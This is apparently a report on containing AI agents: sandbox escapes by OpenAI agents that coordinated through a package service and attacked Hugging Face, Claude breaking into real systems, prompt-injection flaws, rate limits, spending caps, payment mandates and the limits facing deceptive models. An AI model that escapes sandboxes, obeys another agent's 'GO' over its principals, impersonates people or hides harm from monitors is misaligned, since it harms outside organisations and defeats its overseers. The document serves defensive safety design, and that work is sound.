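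The internal team had noticed some of the activity in late May without any of this, but its observations did not reach the leaders of the July response, who did not know how significant the message board was. More alerts would not necessarily have helped. Alderson, in a blog post on these failures, writes that "detection is not containment" and that OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to have struggled with false alarms. The post quotes Anthropic's 31 August admission that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. This resembles approval fatigue, except that the people who stopped paying attention were specialists.

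OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents combined previously unknown flaws in the package service. That validation could not rule out such flaws, as Anderson's argument about testing implies.

The security researcher Thomas Ptacek put more of the blame on the sandbox. In a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he argued that an openly available model from 2025, with the right tools around it, could have escaped in the same way and attacked most networks. In his view, people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Ptacek presented this as his belief, not as a test result. But the sandbox was supposed to contain the agents whatever they tried, so the training problems explain why they attacked it but not why it failed.

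### What OpenAI changed

In the most relevant change, OpenAI says it has built network controls so that compromising a single workload or supporting service does not, by itself, open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. In July, compromising one service had been enough to open such a route. The company is also moving model-written code into more isolated sandboxes and investing in continuous tests in which its own models attack the isolation.

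OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol. For the stronger Astra class, the rule covers every use with tools. Alerts go directly to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, the people on duty are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The agents took about three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's servers, so half an hour would have been soon enough in July, provided that the alert fired. OpenAI has also set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and it eventually wants severe alerts to shut runs down automatically.

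Other changes target the models' behavior through new training, which rewards them for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible and for distrusting instructions from unauthorised sources. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it worked on security, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

Green reports that OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping further reinforcement learning on its newest internal model, after an agent used a basic network service to reach an outside chatbot. The isolation evidently still had a gap.

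### Other incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 evaluation runs. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted by Willison, the prompt told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it before automated scanning led to its removal about an hour later.

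Harvard's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) says both companies' models broke through a sandbox. That fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's, where the internet connection was open from the start. Claude got into the organisations with basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. The sandbox had been set up wrongly, and trying to reach an outside address before the test began would probably have revealed the mistake.

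Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that during its cybersecurity tests of the two companies' models, agents invented online identities and used them to contact real people and companies. Limiting which network addresses an agent can reach does little to prevent this if the agent is allowed to use a site where people exchange messages. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board, and impersonated one of its administrators. OpenAI appears to have known about the incident for months before it became public.

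Commercial products have had similar trouble on a smaller scale. In March, the security company PromptArmor reported that a hidden instruction in a shared project could make a coding agent from the data company Snowflake run a hostile program. The agent could run certain listed commands without approval, and the check missed other commands that a listed command could start. Snowflake has fixed the flaw. Willison distrusts such lists and prefers a sandbox designed on the assumption that a command may do anything its process is allowed to do.

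In October, researchers at Parameter Labs showed that a web page made with ChatGPT could escape its sandboxed preview and read the private data of a signed-in user who opened a shared link. This was possible because a software library in the surrounding page accepted messages from the preview without checking which part of the page had sent them. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid the researchers $5,000.

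### Whether standard isolation still holds

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that standard isolation software had held while custom parts, including Cowork's allowlist proxy, had failed. The natural advice was to use standard software and review one's own additions most carefully. Three months later, the security firm Trail of Bits concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern agent skilled in cyberattack, according to Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026).

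Anthropic's statement described what had happened in products that ordinary customers use for office work and programming. That record is good evidence about accidents and common attacks, but it includes few determined attempts by the most skilled models to break the isolation software. Anthropic had held back one of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, in April because it considered the potential damage too great. A virtual machine probably offers about as much protection for an agent that sorts invoices as it did in May, but a laboratory that tests how well a new model can attack software should no longer rely on a virtual machine.

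The Hugging Face incident also complicates the advice about custom parts, because Artifactory was a commercial product. The purpose a piece of software was built for may matter more than whether it is custom. OpenAI's sandbox used Artifactory as a security boundary even though it was built to deliver packages, unlike gVisor, which was built to contain hostile programs.

The agents also used an application on Modal, a cloud platform, as a base for later attacks. Modal's chief technology officer said that a customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet, and that the platform's isolation had not failed. This statement supports Anthropic's observation, though it comes from the company whose isolation was in question.

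Even a perfect virtual machine could still let an agent affect the system outside it. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes research by Pillar Security in which trusted programs outside a sandbox acted on files that an agent had written inside it.

### Messages between isolated agents

Green draws a different lesson from OpenAI's message board. Each agent had its own sandbox, but the agents could leave instructions for one another in the package service, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green compares this to a worm, a malicious program that copies itself between computers. A worm made of text would need a message that takes over an agent and an agent that passes the message on. Green argues that everything such a worm needs would be in place if email, Slack and shared documents replaced the package service and people's personal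 AI assistants replaced the test agents.

OpenAI's records give some support to the first part. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not extend to real companies. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. But other agents who read the board refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. For the second part, Green cites evidence from OpenAI's alignment researchers that models will pass on injected instructions that copy themselves. Nobody had seen such a worm outside a laboratory when Green wrote in September.

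The comparison with personal assistants has limits. Most of the agents in July ran the same model, with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI believes they learned to collaborate from training in which agents were meant to work together. Personal assistants come from several companies, most of them have some defence against injected instructions, and they read far more text from strangers.

Stricter isolation of each assistant would do little against a worm of this kind, because its messages would travel through services the assistant needs for its work. An allowlist of recipients could confine the worm to people the user already writes to, but many email worms have spread through such contacts. An hourly cap on the messages an assistant may send would slow the worm without anyone having to recognise the dangerous text.

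## Rate limits and resource budgets

A rate limit caps how many actions a system may take in a given time, such as messages per hour, while a resource budget caps a total, such as the money or computing time that a task may use. Both limit how much harm can build up before someone steps in.

### The token bucket

The usual way to enforce a rate limit is a token bucket. The tokens here are permits to act, not the pieces of text that a language model writes. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes an imaginary bucket that gains permits at a steady rate, r, up to its capacity, b. Permits that arrive when the bucket is full are lost. Each action uses one permit. When the bucket is empty, the software can refuse an action or delay it until the next permit arrives.

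Suppose that an agent may delete customer records. Its bucket holds 10 permits and gains one a minute, so the agent can delete 10 records at once and one more each minute after that. In any period of t minutes, the number of deletions is at most

b + rt

because every permit the agent uses was either in the bucket at the start, where there is room for only b, or arrived during the period. Shenker, Partridge and Guerin (1997), in *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service*, an internet standard, require data traffic to obey the same rule over all time periods. A simple counter that resets every hour doesn't give this guarantee. With a cap of 40 an hour, an agent could delete 40 records just before the reset and 40 more just after it.

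Over 30 minutes, the bucket allows 10 + 30 = 40 deletions. If each one costs $50 to repair and someone notices after 30 minutes, the loss is at most $2,000. Slower detection makes the same limit much less useful:

| Time until someone stops the agent | Most deletions | Most damage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15 | $750 |
| 30 minutes | 40 | $2,000 |
| 8 hours | 490 | $24,500 |
| 5 weeks | 50,410 | $2,520,500 |

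A rate limit therefore gives operators more time to catch a problem, so it is only as useful as their ability to detect one. Five weeks is plausible, since OpenAI took longer than that to open a security incident after its agents first reached the internet.

A designer can also apply two buckets at once, one to limit short bursts and one to limit the total over a longer period. If the agent also had to take a permit from a second bucket that holds 50 and gains 50 a day, it could delete at most 66 records in eight hours instead of 490. The limit over 30 minutes would stay at 40.

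### Actions, computing, tokens and money

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket in everyday use. The company sets separate limits on the requests a customer sends each minute, the tokens of text its models read and write each minute, and the customer's monthly spending. On the lowest standard tier, an organisation can send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens a minute, receive up to 100,000 output tokens a minute, and spend up to $500 a month.

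These limits cannot replace one another. For example, input that Anthropic has stored from an earlier request does not count towards the input limit, but the customer still pays for it at a reduced price. A token limit also does little to limit damage, because a command that deletes a database can be very short.

An agent's use of computing resources needs its own limits. Zhang's Agent libOS can cap tool calls, data read and written, processor time, running time and memory. It counts a helper agent's usage against both the helper and the agent that started it, so an agent cannot enlarge its budget by starting helpers.

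Limits on actions usually restrict harm most directly. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud systems, limits how many changes an agent may make in a given period, as well as its tool calls, tokens and spending. The cap on changes protects the system, and the caps on tokens and spending protect whoever pays for the agent. Payments the agent makes to other people need separate caps.

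### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops a run when some measurement crosses a threshold. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes the version for ordinary software, which keeps a program from repeatedly calling a broken service. A proxy counts recent failures and, if too many occur within a set time, immediately blocks further calls. After a waiting period, it tests whether the service works again.

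An agent's breaker can respond to other signs of trouble. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, it opens when the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same thing, when rules repeatedly block the agent's actions, or when a change does not help with the problem that prompted it. A person then takes over the problem. Blocked actions are a useful signal because an agent may respond to a block by trying another harmful action, as Ray's experiments suggested.

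Breakers can also respond to spending. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for teams of coding agents, reports that one runaway agent used about $15 of tokens before anyone detected it. The paper estimates that uncontrolled failures among ten or more agents could cost over $100 an hour, and recommends a warning at 80% of the budget, a slowdown at 90% and a stop at 100%.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the breaker fails. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a spending cap for companies whose developers share one account. If the database that holds the running totals does not respond within two seconds, the gateway lets the request through by default, though an administrator can set it to refuse requests instead. The default keeps developers working during a fault, but it violates Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked.

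### A catalogue of overruns

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases from 21 agent frameworks in which agents spent more than their users intended. The most expensive case cost one user about $2,150. In another, Claude Code cost a user $235 in four days. Many of the problems in the wider collection were retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a failing step and adds a charge each time. Developers often fixed a reported fault within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before at least one user paid for it.

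The cases come from public bug reports on GitHub. Khan chose popular projects that offered a budget setting or had a report of runaway costs, and searched their reports for terms such as "budget" and "infinite loop". Of 167 candidate reports, 110 met the criteria. These were the 63 confirmed overruns and 47 others, most of which were requests for budget features or developers' admissions that such features were missing or broken. A second person classified the reports independently and mostly agreed.

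This is good evidence that the problem recurs in software written by different teams. It cannot show how common overruns are, because Khan looked in projects likely to have them and did not count the runs that stayed within budget. A check of 20 other projects, chosen only by popularity, found relevant reports in 12, which makes it less likely that the search terms created the pattern. This check doesn't measure the share of runs that overspend either.

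### Why counting afterwards overshoots

The exact cost of a model call is unknown until the model finishes writing. A system that adds up the cost after each call and refuses the next one once the total reaches the cap can therefore overspend. Suppose the cap is $10, agents sharing it have spent $9.90, and the next call costs $0.50. The system allows the call because $9.90 is below the cap, and the total becomes $10.40. If 20 agents each make such a call at the same moment, the total reaches $19.90.

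Khan compared five existing arrangements on a task with a retry loop and a two-cent spending cap. Three limited the number of steps, and two added up the cost after each call. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. A system that checked the maximum cost before each call never exceeded it.

### Reserving the maximum first

This kind of budget sets aside the most that a call could cost, and corrects the amount afterwards. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, place it in a gateway that every model call and tool call must pass through. For a model call with $1.00 left in the budget, it could work like this:

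1. The gateway measures the input, which will cost $0.10, and sets a maximum length for the reply, which could cost up to $0.40.
2. It reserves the full $0.50, leaving $0.50 for other calls. If less than $0.50 had been available, it would have refused the call.
3. It sends the request to the model.
4. The reply is short and the whole call costs $0.18. The gateway records that amount and returns the other $0.32 to the budget, which now holds $0.82.

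If no call costs more than its reservation, total spending cannot exceed the cap, whatever the agent does. If a crash occurs between sending the request and recording the result, the provider may still have charged for the call. When the outcome is unknown, Zhang's software counts the full reservation as spent unless it has a better measurement.

The guarantee holds only if the provider enforces the maximum length, reports usage honestly and keeps its prices the same. Khan warns that the maximum length may not cover a reasoning model's hidden reasoning, which the customer also pays for. With such models, this kind of budget only backs up the provider's own limits on reasoning. This is a serious gap because many agents now use reasoning models.

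Khan's default method was cautious, reserving four to six times the real cost. At six times the cost, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would have to set aside about $3,000 a day to spend $500. In a test with a five-cent cap, the system completed 22 of 40 tasks, refused the other 18 and left almost a fifth of the money unspent. Having the provider count the input first brought reservations close to the real cost, but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

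### Agents that share a budget

Even a check before each call can fail if several agents share the budget. Khan gave three agents a shared cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each agent needed to make one call that cost 23 units. With an unprotected counter, all three checked the total before any had recorded a cost, so every check passed and they spent 69 units. This happened in all 30 runs.

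Three more careful designs stayed within the cap in every one of their 30 runs:

- **A locked counter in Python.** Only one agent at a time could check the total and reserve money. Each reservation was 31 units, so there was room for only one agent's call.
- **A locked counter in Rust.** This used the same method in another programming language, though with a much cheaper call.
- **A budget split in advance.** Each agent received its own 20 units. That was less than a reservation, so none of them could make a call. With a cap of 100, each received 33 units and all three calls went through.

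The runs were nearly identical, so the 30 out of 30 result shows how the fault works but does not estimate how often it happens in practice. The unprotected counter would have caused no overrun with a cap of 69 units or more, so a programmer could easily miss the fault in testing.

Khan wrote the split budget so that, before a program can run, Rust's compiler rejects any code that copies a budget or spends it twice. A correctly locked counter is just as safe while the system runs, but programmers have to remember to use the lock.

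### Attacks on the bill

Attackers can also cause overspending. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which a malicious or compromised tool returns oversized results. The agent's software keeps these results in the conversation, so the user pays for them again with every later model call.

One defence checks limits on conversation size, conversation growth rate, number of tool calls and total cost before each call. The limits cut off all 123 replays of 41 recorded attacks, each run under strict, moderate and relaxed settings. Live tests are more informative because a recorded attack cannot adapt to the defence. In those tests, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next model call, and a separate cap on message size stopped the other two. With moderate settings, the growth check raised a false alarm in 2 of 1,050 harmless cases.

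The cost limit works as a circuit breaker. It stops calls made after spending crosses the threshold, but not the call that crosses it. In tests designed to stay close to the limits, the highest total was $0.105 against a limit of $0.10. More expensive calls could exceed the limit by more.

Simple caps interfered much more with long tasks. The original limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 legitimate 8- to 12-step tasks that the researchers tried. A version that accounts for the conversation's growth still stopped the recorded attacks and interrupted none of the 60 tasks, but the researchers had used those same tasks to design it.

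An agent with a fixed cost cap of $0.10 finished only 13 of 24 tasks. It finished 22 when the cap could rise to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the agent made progress. Ordinary software verified the progress, so neither the model nor a tool could raise the cap by claiming success. The larger budget probably explains part of the improvement, but the comparison did not include a fixed cap of $0.16, which would have shown how much.

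A spending cap alone limits the bill, but an attacker can still use up the budget and leave the task unfinished, which may have been the attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues therefore keep a small separate reserve for recovering from interruptions. Each part of a task receives its normal budget once, and retrying or replanning does not renew it. All recovery attempts draw on the same reserve, which is not refilled during the task, so an attacker cannot push spending beyond these limits by causing endless errors.

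Such defences seem to be rare. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of code for tool servers and the software that connects agents to them, and found signs of at least one of the four kinds of limit in only 71. But the scan did not cover the software that runs the agent, which is where they argue the limits belong, so the share of agents with some protection could be higher.

### Harm that stays within the limit

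A single action may cause serious harm, but a bucket that takes one permit per deletion treats a draft and a company's only backup alike. Designers can require more permits for riskier actions, much as some networks limit bytes instead of packets, or set a lower limit for particular tools. The count also depends on where they measure it. A command that deletes a folder of 1,000 files is one tool call at the harness but 1,000 deletions at the operating system. If even one instance of an action would be unacceptable, the agent needs a ban or an approval rule instead of a rate limit.

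An agent that does harm slowly can stay under the limit indefinitely. The agent in the first example could delete 1,440 records a day without ever waiting more than a minute, and one that falsified a single payroll record each day would stay far below the limit. A cap on the agent's lifetime total would eventually stop both. It would also stop an honest agent, so someone would have to renew the cap, and this would protect the company only if that person checked what the agent had been doing.

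A limit on each account does not limit what many accounts can do together. N accounts with separate buckets can take up to N(b + rt) actions in total, so ten agents like the one in the example could delete 400 records in 30 minutes and cause $20,000 of damage. In Anthropic's gateway, an organisation-wide cap of $500 a month applies to each developer separately, so 200 developers would be able to spend $100,000 a month.

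*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for giving agents access to tools, requires a rate limit for each combination of access key and network address, so that a thief with one stolen key cannot copy data quickly. It also recommends limits for each application and each customer organisation, because someone using a valid key could spread requests across many customers. A single cap shared by all accounts would limit total use, but one runaway agent could use up everyone else's allowance.

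## Transaction caps and payment mandates

A transaction cap limits the value of one payment or of all payments in a period. Trading firms needed such caps long before language models began to buy things, because their software can commit money much faster than people can react.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. According to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2013), the fault dated from 2005, when Knight moved some code and broke an unused function it had left in the program. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and certain orders then triggered the broken function. The program could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent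 over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error and mentioned the program. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day. Once trading began, even a prompt human response would have been expensive, since the eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

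A rule against this kind of failure had been in force since July 2011. The market access rule (15c3-5) requires brokers to check every order before it reaches an exchange and to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. When it adopted the rule, the SEC (2010) was worried about brokers that let customers trade under the broker's name and relied on the customers' assurances that they had suitable controls. The rule requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks, with narrow exceptions for customers that are also brokers. In effect, it applies Anderson's first two requirements to trading, because every order has to pass the checks and the customer cannot alter them.

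Knight had some financial controls, but they could not stop these orders. The SEC found no adequate check just before orders went to the market, such as comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. That comparison would have worked without any knowledge of the fault, because Knight was sending out millions of orders in response to 212 incoming ones. Knight's financial limits could not block orders that took the firm as a whole over its capital threshold, and the account that collected the unwanted shares was not linked to the automated controls on the firm's total exposure. In its reviews, Knight had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. The firm paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

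Brokers still make related mistakes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of a 2026 report by the body that oversees US brokers, lists the faults its examiners found:

- Some firms set limits at levels that made no sense for their business.
- Some raised a limit during the day without approval, or did not return it to its old value afterwards.
- Some ran several separate control systems and never considered their combined effect.
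- Some exempted certain types of order from the checks.
- Some let an exchange or another supplier choose the limits for them.

FINRA does not report how common each fault is. All of them could easily occur with a purchasing agent too. For example, an owner might raise the agent's limit for one large order and forget to lower it. FINRA recommends hard blocks, which stop an order. Where staff can release a blocked order, it recommends that they record their reasons and that a supervisor reviews them separately.

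### The parts of a payment policy

Suppose a small company lets an agent pay its suppliers under the following policy. Each part of the policy leaves a gap that another part has to cover.

| Part | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per payment | $100 | Many small payments |
| Limit per period | $300 a day | Steady losses over many days |
| Approved recipients | Five suppliers | A wrong or needless payment to one of the five |
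| Expiry | After 30 days | Any loss before that date |
| Revocation | The owner can cancel at any time | Any loss before the owner notices |

The limit per payment gives someone a chance to notice the first bad payment before the second. The list of recipients makes the money easier to recover, because a regular supplier is more likely than a thief to return an overpayment. Neither reduces the most that the agent can lose in a day, since three payments of $100 to a listed supplier still reach the daily limit.

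The daily limit can apply to a fixed or a rolling period. A fixed day has the same weakness as the hourly counter in the previous section, since the agent could spend $600 within minutes around midnight. A rolling limit counts everything spent in the last 24 hours, so the software has to store the time of each payment instead of a single total. A rolling limit can also block legitimate payments, since an agent that spent its $300 at 4 p.m. cannot pay a bill the next morning.

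As with a rate limit, the greatest possible loss depends on the time to detection:

| Time until someone revokes the policy | Greatest loss, fixed day | Greatest loss, rolling 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $600 | $300 |
| 24 hours | $600 | $300 |
| 72 hours | $1,200 | $900 |
| Never (the policy expires after 30 days) | $9,300 | $9,000 |

If a clerk reviews the payments at 9 a.m. every weekday, the worst time for a fault is just after Friday's review. The agent then has 72 hours until the next review, spread over four calendar days. A fixed limit of $300 per calendar day allows 4 × $300 = $1,200 in that time, while a rolling limit of $300 per 24 hours allows 3 × $300 = $900. The difference is never more than one day's limit, so a rolling period matters most when the limit is high and detection is fast. When detection is slow, an earlier expiry date helps much more.

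These figures assume that the software reserves the money before it approves a payment, which avoids the shared-counter errors described in the previous section. They also assume that a revocation takes effect immediately wherever the software approves payments.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

A company can enforce such a policy in its own software, but the shop and the bank receive what looks like an ordinary card payment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a framework for sharing this information.

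The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) conveys this information in mandates, which are digitally signed permissions. Google announced the protocol in September 2025. In April 2026, Google contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its work on replacing passwords, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. The current version, 0.2, added support for purchases with no person present, according to the FIDO Alliance.

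AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires conventional code to do all the checking, even if a company uses a language model for the rest of its part in the sale.

A purchase needs a checkout mandate, which covers the goods, and a payment mandate, which covers the money. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, and a closed one authorises a single, exact purchase. The documentation's sample data describe a pair of trainers:

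| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Open | One pair of a named model from one named shop | Up to $200 to that shop |
| Closed | The shop's final cart, with the trainers at $199 | $199 from one card for that cart |
| Who checks it | The shop | The wallet provider, the card network and the payment processor |

If the user is present, the agent assembles the cart and a trusted surface displays it. A trusted surface is a screen run by ordinary software with no language model, such as a wallet app. The user approves the exact items and price, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both closed mandates with the user's key, so the agent never has the authority to decide on its own.

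When no person will be present, the user approves the conditions in advance:

1. The agent drafts the two open mandates.
2. The trusted surface shows the conditions to the user and signs them after the user approves. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The user leaves. Later the agent finds the trainers for $199, and the shop signs the cart to confirm what it is offering.
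4. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key. Both contain a hash of the cart, a short code computed from its contents, so neither works for a different purchase.
5. The wallet provider checks the signatures on the payment mandates and whether the amount and the shop meet the user's conditions. If they do, it issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The shop checks the checkout mandates against its own cart.
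7. The payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this cart and takes the money. The processor and the shop both issue signed receipts.

A checker must reject any condition it does not recognise. The shop or the wallet provider can also bring the user back to approve the final purchase in person.

AP2's conditions cover most of the payment policy above. They can limit the amount of each payment, the total budget, the recipients and the dates. For repeated payments, the protocol measures the time since the last payment, so a monthly mandate does not allow one payment on 31 January and another on 1 February. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the task, and the sample mandates last an hour.

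The documentation covers revocation less thoroughly. It recommends that the shopping agent's software let users manage active mandates, but treats managing them through a separate wallet as out of scope. A user who no longer trusts the agent may therefore have to cancel a mandate through the agent's own software or ask the bank to block the card.

The protection against using one open mandate for several purchases has a similar weakness. The conventional code around the agent's language model must not sign a second purchase unless it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. Wallet providers, networks and processors may refuse overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. The protection therefore depends on that code, which holds the signing key, though not on the model itself.

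The safeguard also relies on trusting the shop, even though the shop profits from the sale. The wallet provider receives the payment mandate but, to protect privacy, not the list of goods. It can catch a wrong amount or recipient, but only the shop checks the conditions on the goods, unless there is a later dispute. The safeguard also depends on the user's attention, because the agent drafts the conditions. A misled agent could ask for a limit of $2,000, and a user who approves many such requests might not notice.

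There is little evidence yet about how well AP2 works in practice. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, described it in early 2026 as a research proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation. Google's sample programs use mock payment services, so they demonstrate the exchange of messages but not resistance to real fraud.

### Authority to buy and good judgement

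Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, lists what must be established for fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators: what the user authorised, what the agent could do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. A valid set of mandates is good evidence on all three points, but not evidence that the purchase was wise.

Suppose the user had approved two shops, and hidden text on a web page led the agent to pay $199 at one when the other sold the same trainers for $120. Every signature would be valid and every condition met, yet the user would have overpaid by $79. According to AP2's documentation, an injected instruction can cause a poor purchase, and the conditions only limit the damage, here to $200. Tighter conditions would leave less room for bad choices, but specifying the exact product, shop and price would require the user to do most of the shopping.

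The mandates and receipts also provide a record for disputes. This should help a user whose agent bought something outside the conditions. It might count against a user whose agent made a bad purchase within them, because the record would show that the user had agreed to those conditions. AP2 leaves the rules on liability to the payment networks.

### Replaying human attacks on a payment agent

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) measured how much protection a payment check adds to a model's own caution. Uchibeke founded the company that makes the check, and also designed, ran and analysed the experiment, which is a clear conflict of interest. However, the main outcome is simply where the simulated money went, and others can recount it from the released data.

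The attacks came from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to talk an agent at a simulated bank into making forbidden transfers. Uchibeke collected 4,371 attacks from 1,128 sessions and replayed them against 14 models from eight developers, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Some runs used only the attacker's last message, and others used the whole series. In half of the setups, the bank carried out every transfer the model requested. In the other half, conventional software first checked each request against a policy on recipients and amounts.

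The main comparison covers the three policy levels that allowed payments to some recipients and not others.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a payment to an approved recipient | 28,380 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a forbidden transfer | 140 | 0 |

The two columns do not contain exactly the same runs, because some tests with the check were incomplete. In the 68,970 pairs of runs with the same model, attack and form of replay, there were 105 forbidden transfers without the check and 0 with it.

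The runs are not independent, since one person's session could produce many similar attacks, so Uchibeke counts sessions instead. With the check, none of 790 sessions led to a forbidden transfer, which puts the true rate at no more than 0.38% of sessions at 95% confidence. Without the check, 24 of the 790 sessions (3.0%) led to at least one. The check therefore made a real difference on these attacks, but the bound does not apply to other kinds of attack.

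Without the check, one session accounted for 67 of the 140 failures, and ten sessions accounted for 90% of them. Most of the failures involved messages containing a forged result from the bank's tool for verifying recipients, which led seven of the models to treat an unapproved recipient as verified. These messages could not fool the check because it compared the actual recipient with the list and ignored the conversation. Five models made no forbidden transfers even without the check, and no single attack worked on more than five models. Changing models would probably stop a known attack, as Uchibeke notes, but would give no general protection.

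Zero forbidden transfers is also roughly what one should expect, because the check enforced the same list that defined a forbidden transfer. Any such transfer would have meant a fault in the software. The replayed attacks were messages to the agent and did not test the security of the check's own code or policy files. At one level, the tested version was also stricter than the company's published policy.

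The check achieved zero while refusing only 187 of 25,640 transfer requests, 148 of them because of the recipient. Nearly all the successful payments came from one level, where the agent's instructions were to make properly documented transfers to a single approved address. But everyone in the contest was trying to extract money, and Uchibeke did not judge whether these payments were justified. A careful bank employee might have refused some of them. The low refusal rate also does not show how often the check would obstruct honest customers, because the test had none.

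### Many small losses from a blockchain wallet

When software trades through a blockchain wallet, the market can change between the check and the trade. For example, an attacker who sees a pending trade can move the price first. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a guard that simulates the transaction and calculates conditions that would keep the result within the owner's policy, such as a minimum amount the wallet must receive. The wallet then carries out the transaction and checks the conditions as one indivisible step. If any condition fails, the whole transaction is undone.

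In Ghosh's own test suite, the guard prevented 131 of 140 harmful scenarios and allowed 117 of 120 harmless ones. A version that only simulated each transaction beforehand missed all 50 scenarios in which conditions changed after the check. A clean simulation could also mislead a language model acting as reviewer, which approved one kind of attack in two of five cases without the simulation and in all five with it.

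All nine failures came from a series of individually acceptable trades. The policy allowed a loss of up to 3% on each trade to cover ordinary costs, and the attacker's exchange took about 1.8% each time. No rule about single trades could stop this without also blocking normal trading. A $5,000 cap on the session's total losses limited the damage to at most $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without the guard.

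Because the cap counts ordinary fees as losses, it blocked nine of 200 harmless transactions across five simulated sessions of 40 each. It also resets each session, so an attacker who can open new sessions could take up to $5,000 in each one. A rolling cap across all sessions would limit that loss too, but it would probably block more honest trades.

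## What a determined or deceptive model could still do

In Ghosh's tests, the exchange got past the guard by taking a little from each of many acceptable trades. The exchange was an attacker outside the model, but a model could look for such gaps itself. A determined model keeps looking for another path after it is blocked, and a deceptive one behaves well only while it expects to be checked.

A model can be determined or deceptive without being both. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents kept finding new ways out of their sandboxes, but some of them wrote openly that their actions were probably unauthorised. A deceptive model might follow every rule for months and break one only when it expected nobody to notice.

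### Which safeguards each trait strains

Persistence helps most against safeguards with many ways around them, such as a sandbox or a list of forbidden commands, and against judges whose answers depend on wording. It is nearly useless against a limit on a correct running total. If a payment service refuses any payment that would bring the total above $100, the thousandth request for $101 fails for the same reason as the first. To exceed the limit, the agent would have to find a fault in the service or a payment that the service does not count.

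Deception weakens approval prompts, reviewers, circuit breakers and the tests developers use to decide how much access a model gets, because they all depend on detecting a problem. It also weakens rate limits, because an agent that makes harmful actions look routine has longer to do damage before someone stops it.

A counter or network proxy applies its limit whatever reasons a model gives, but a model can mislead the people who set, relax or approve limits. In the most serious case that Britain's AI Security Institute found in its own tests (AISI, 2026), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. A model could also gain looser limits by behaving well for long enough. Developers already give more access to models they trust more, and a deceptive model's record could look as good as an honest one's.

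### Five kinds of weakness

| Kind of weakness | Safeguards that leave it open | Published remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm done with permitted actions** | All of them, especially permission rules, sandboxes and payment mandates | Narrower permissions for each task, and caps on totals |
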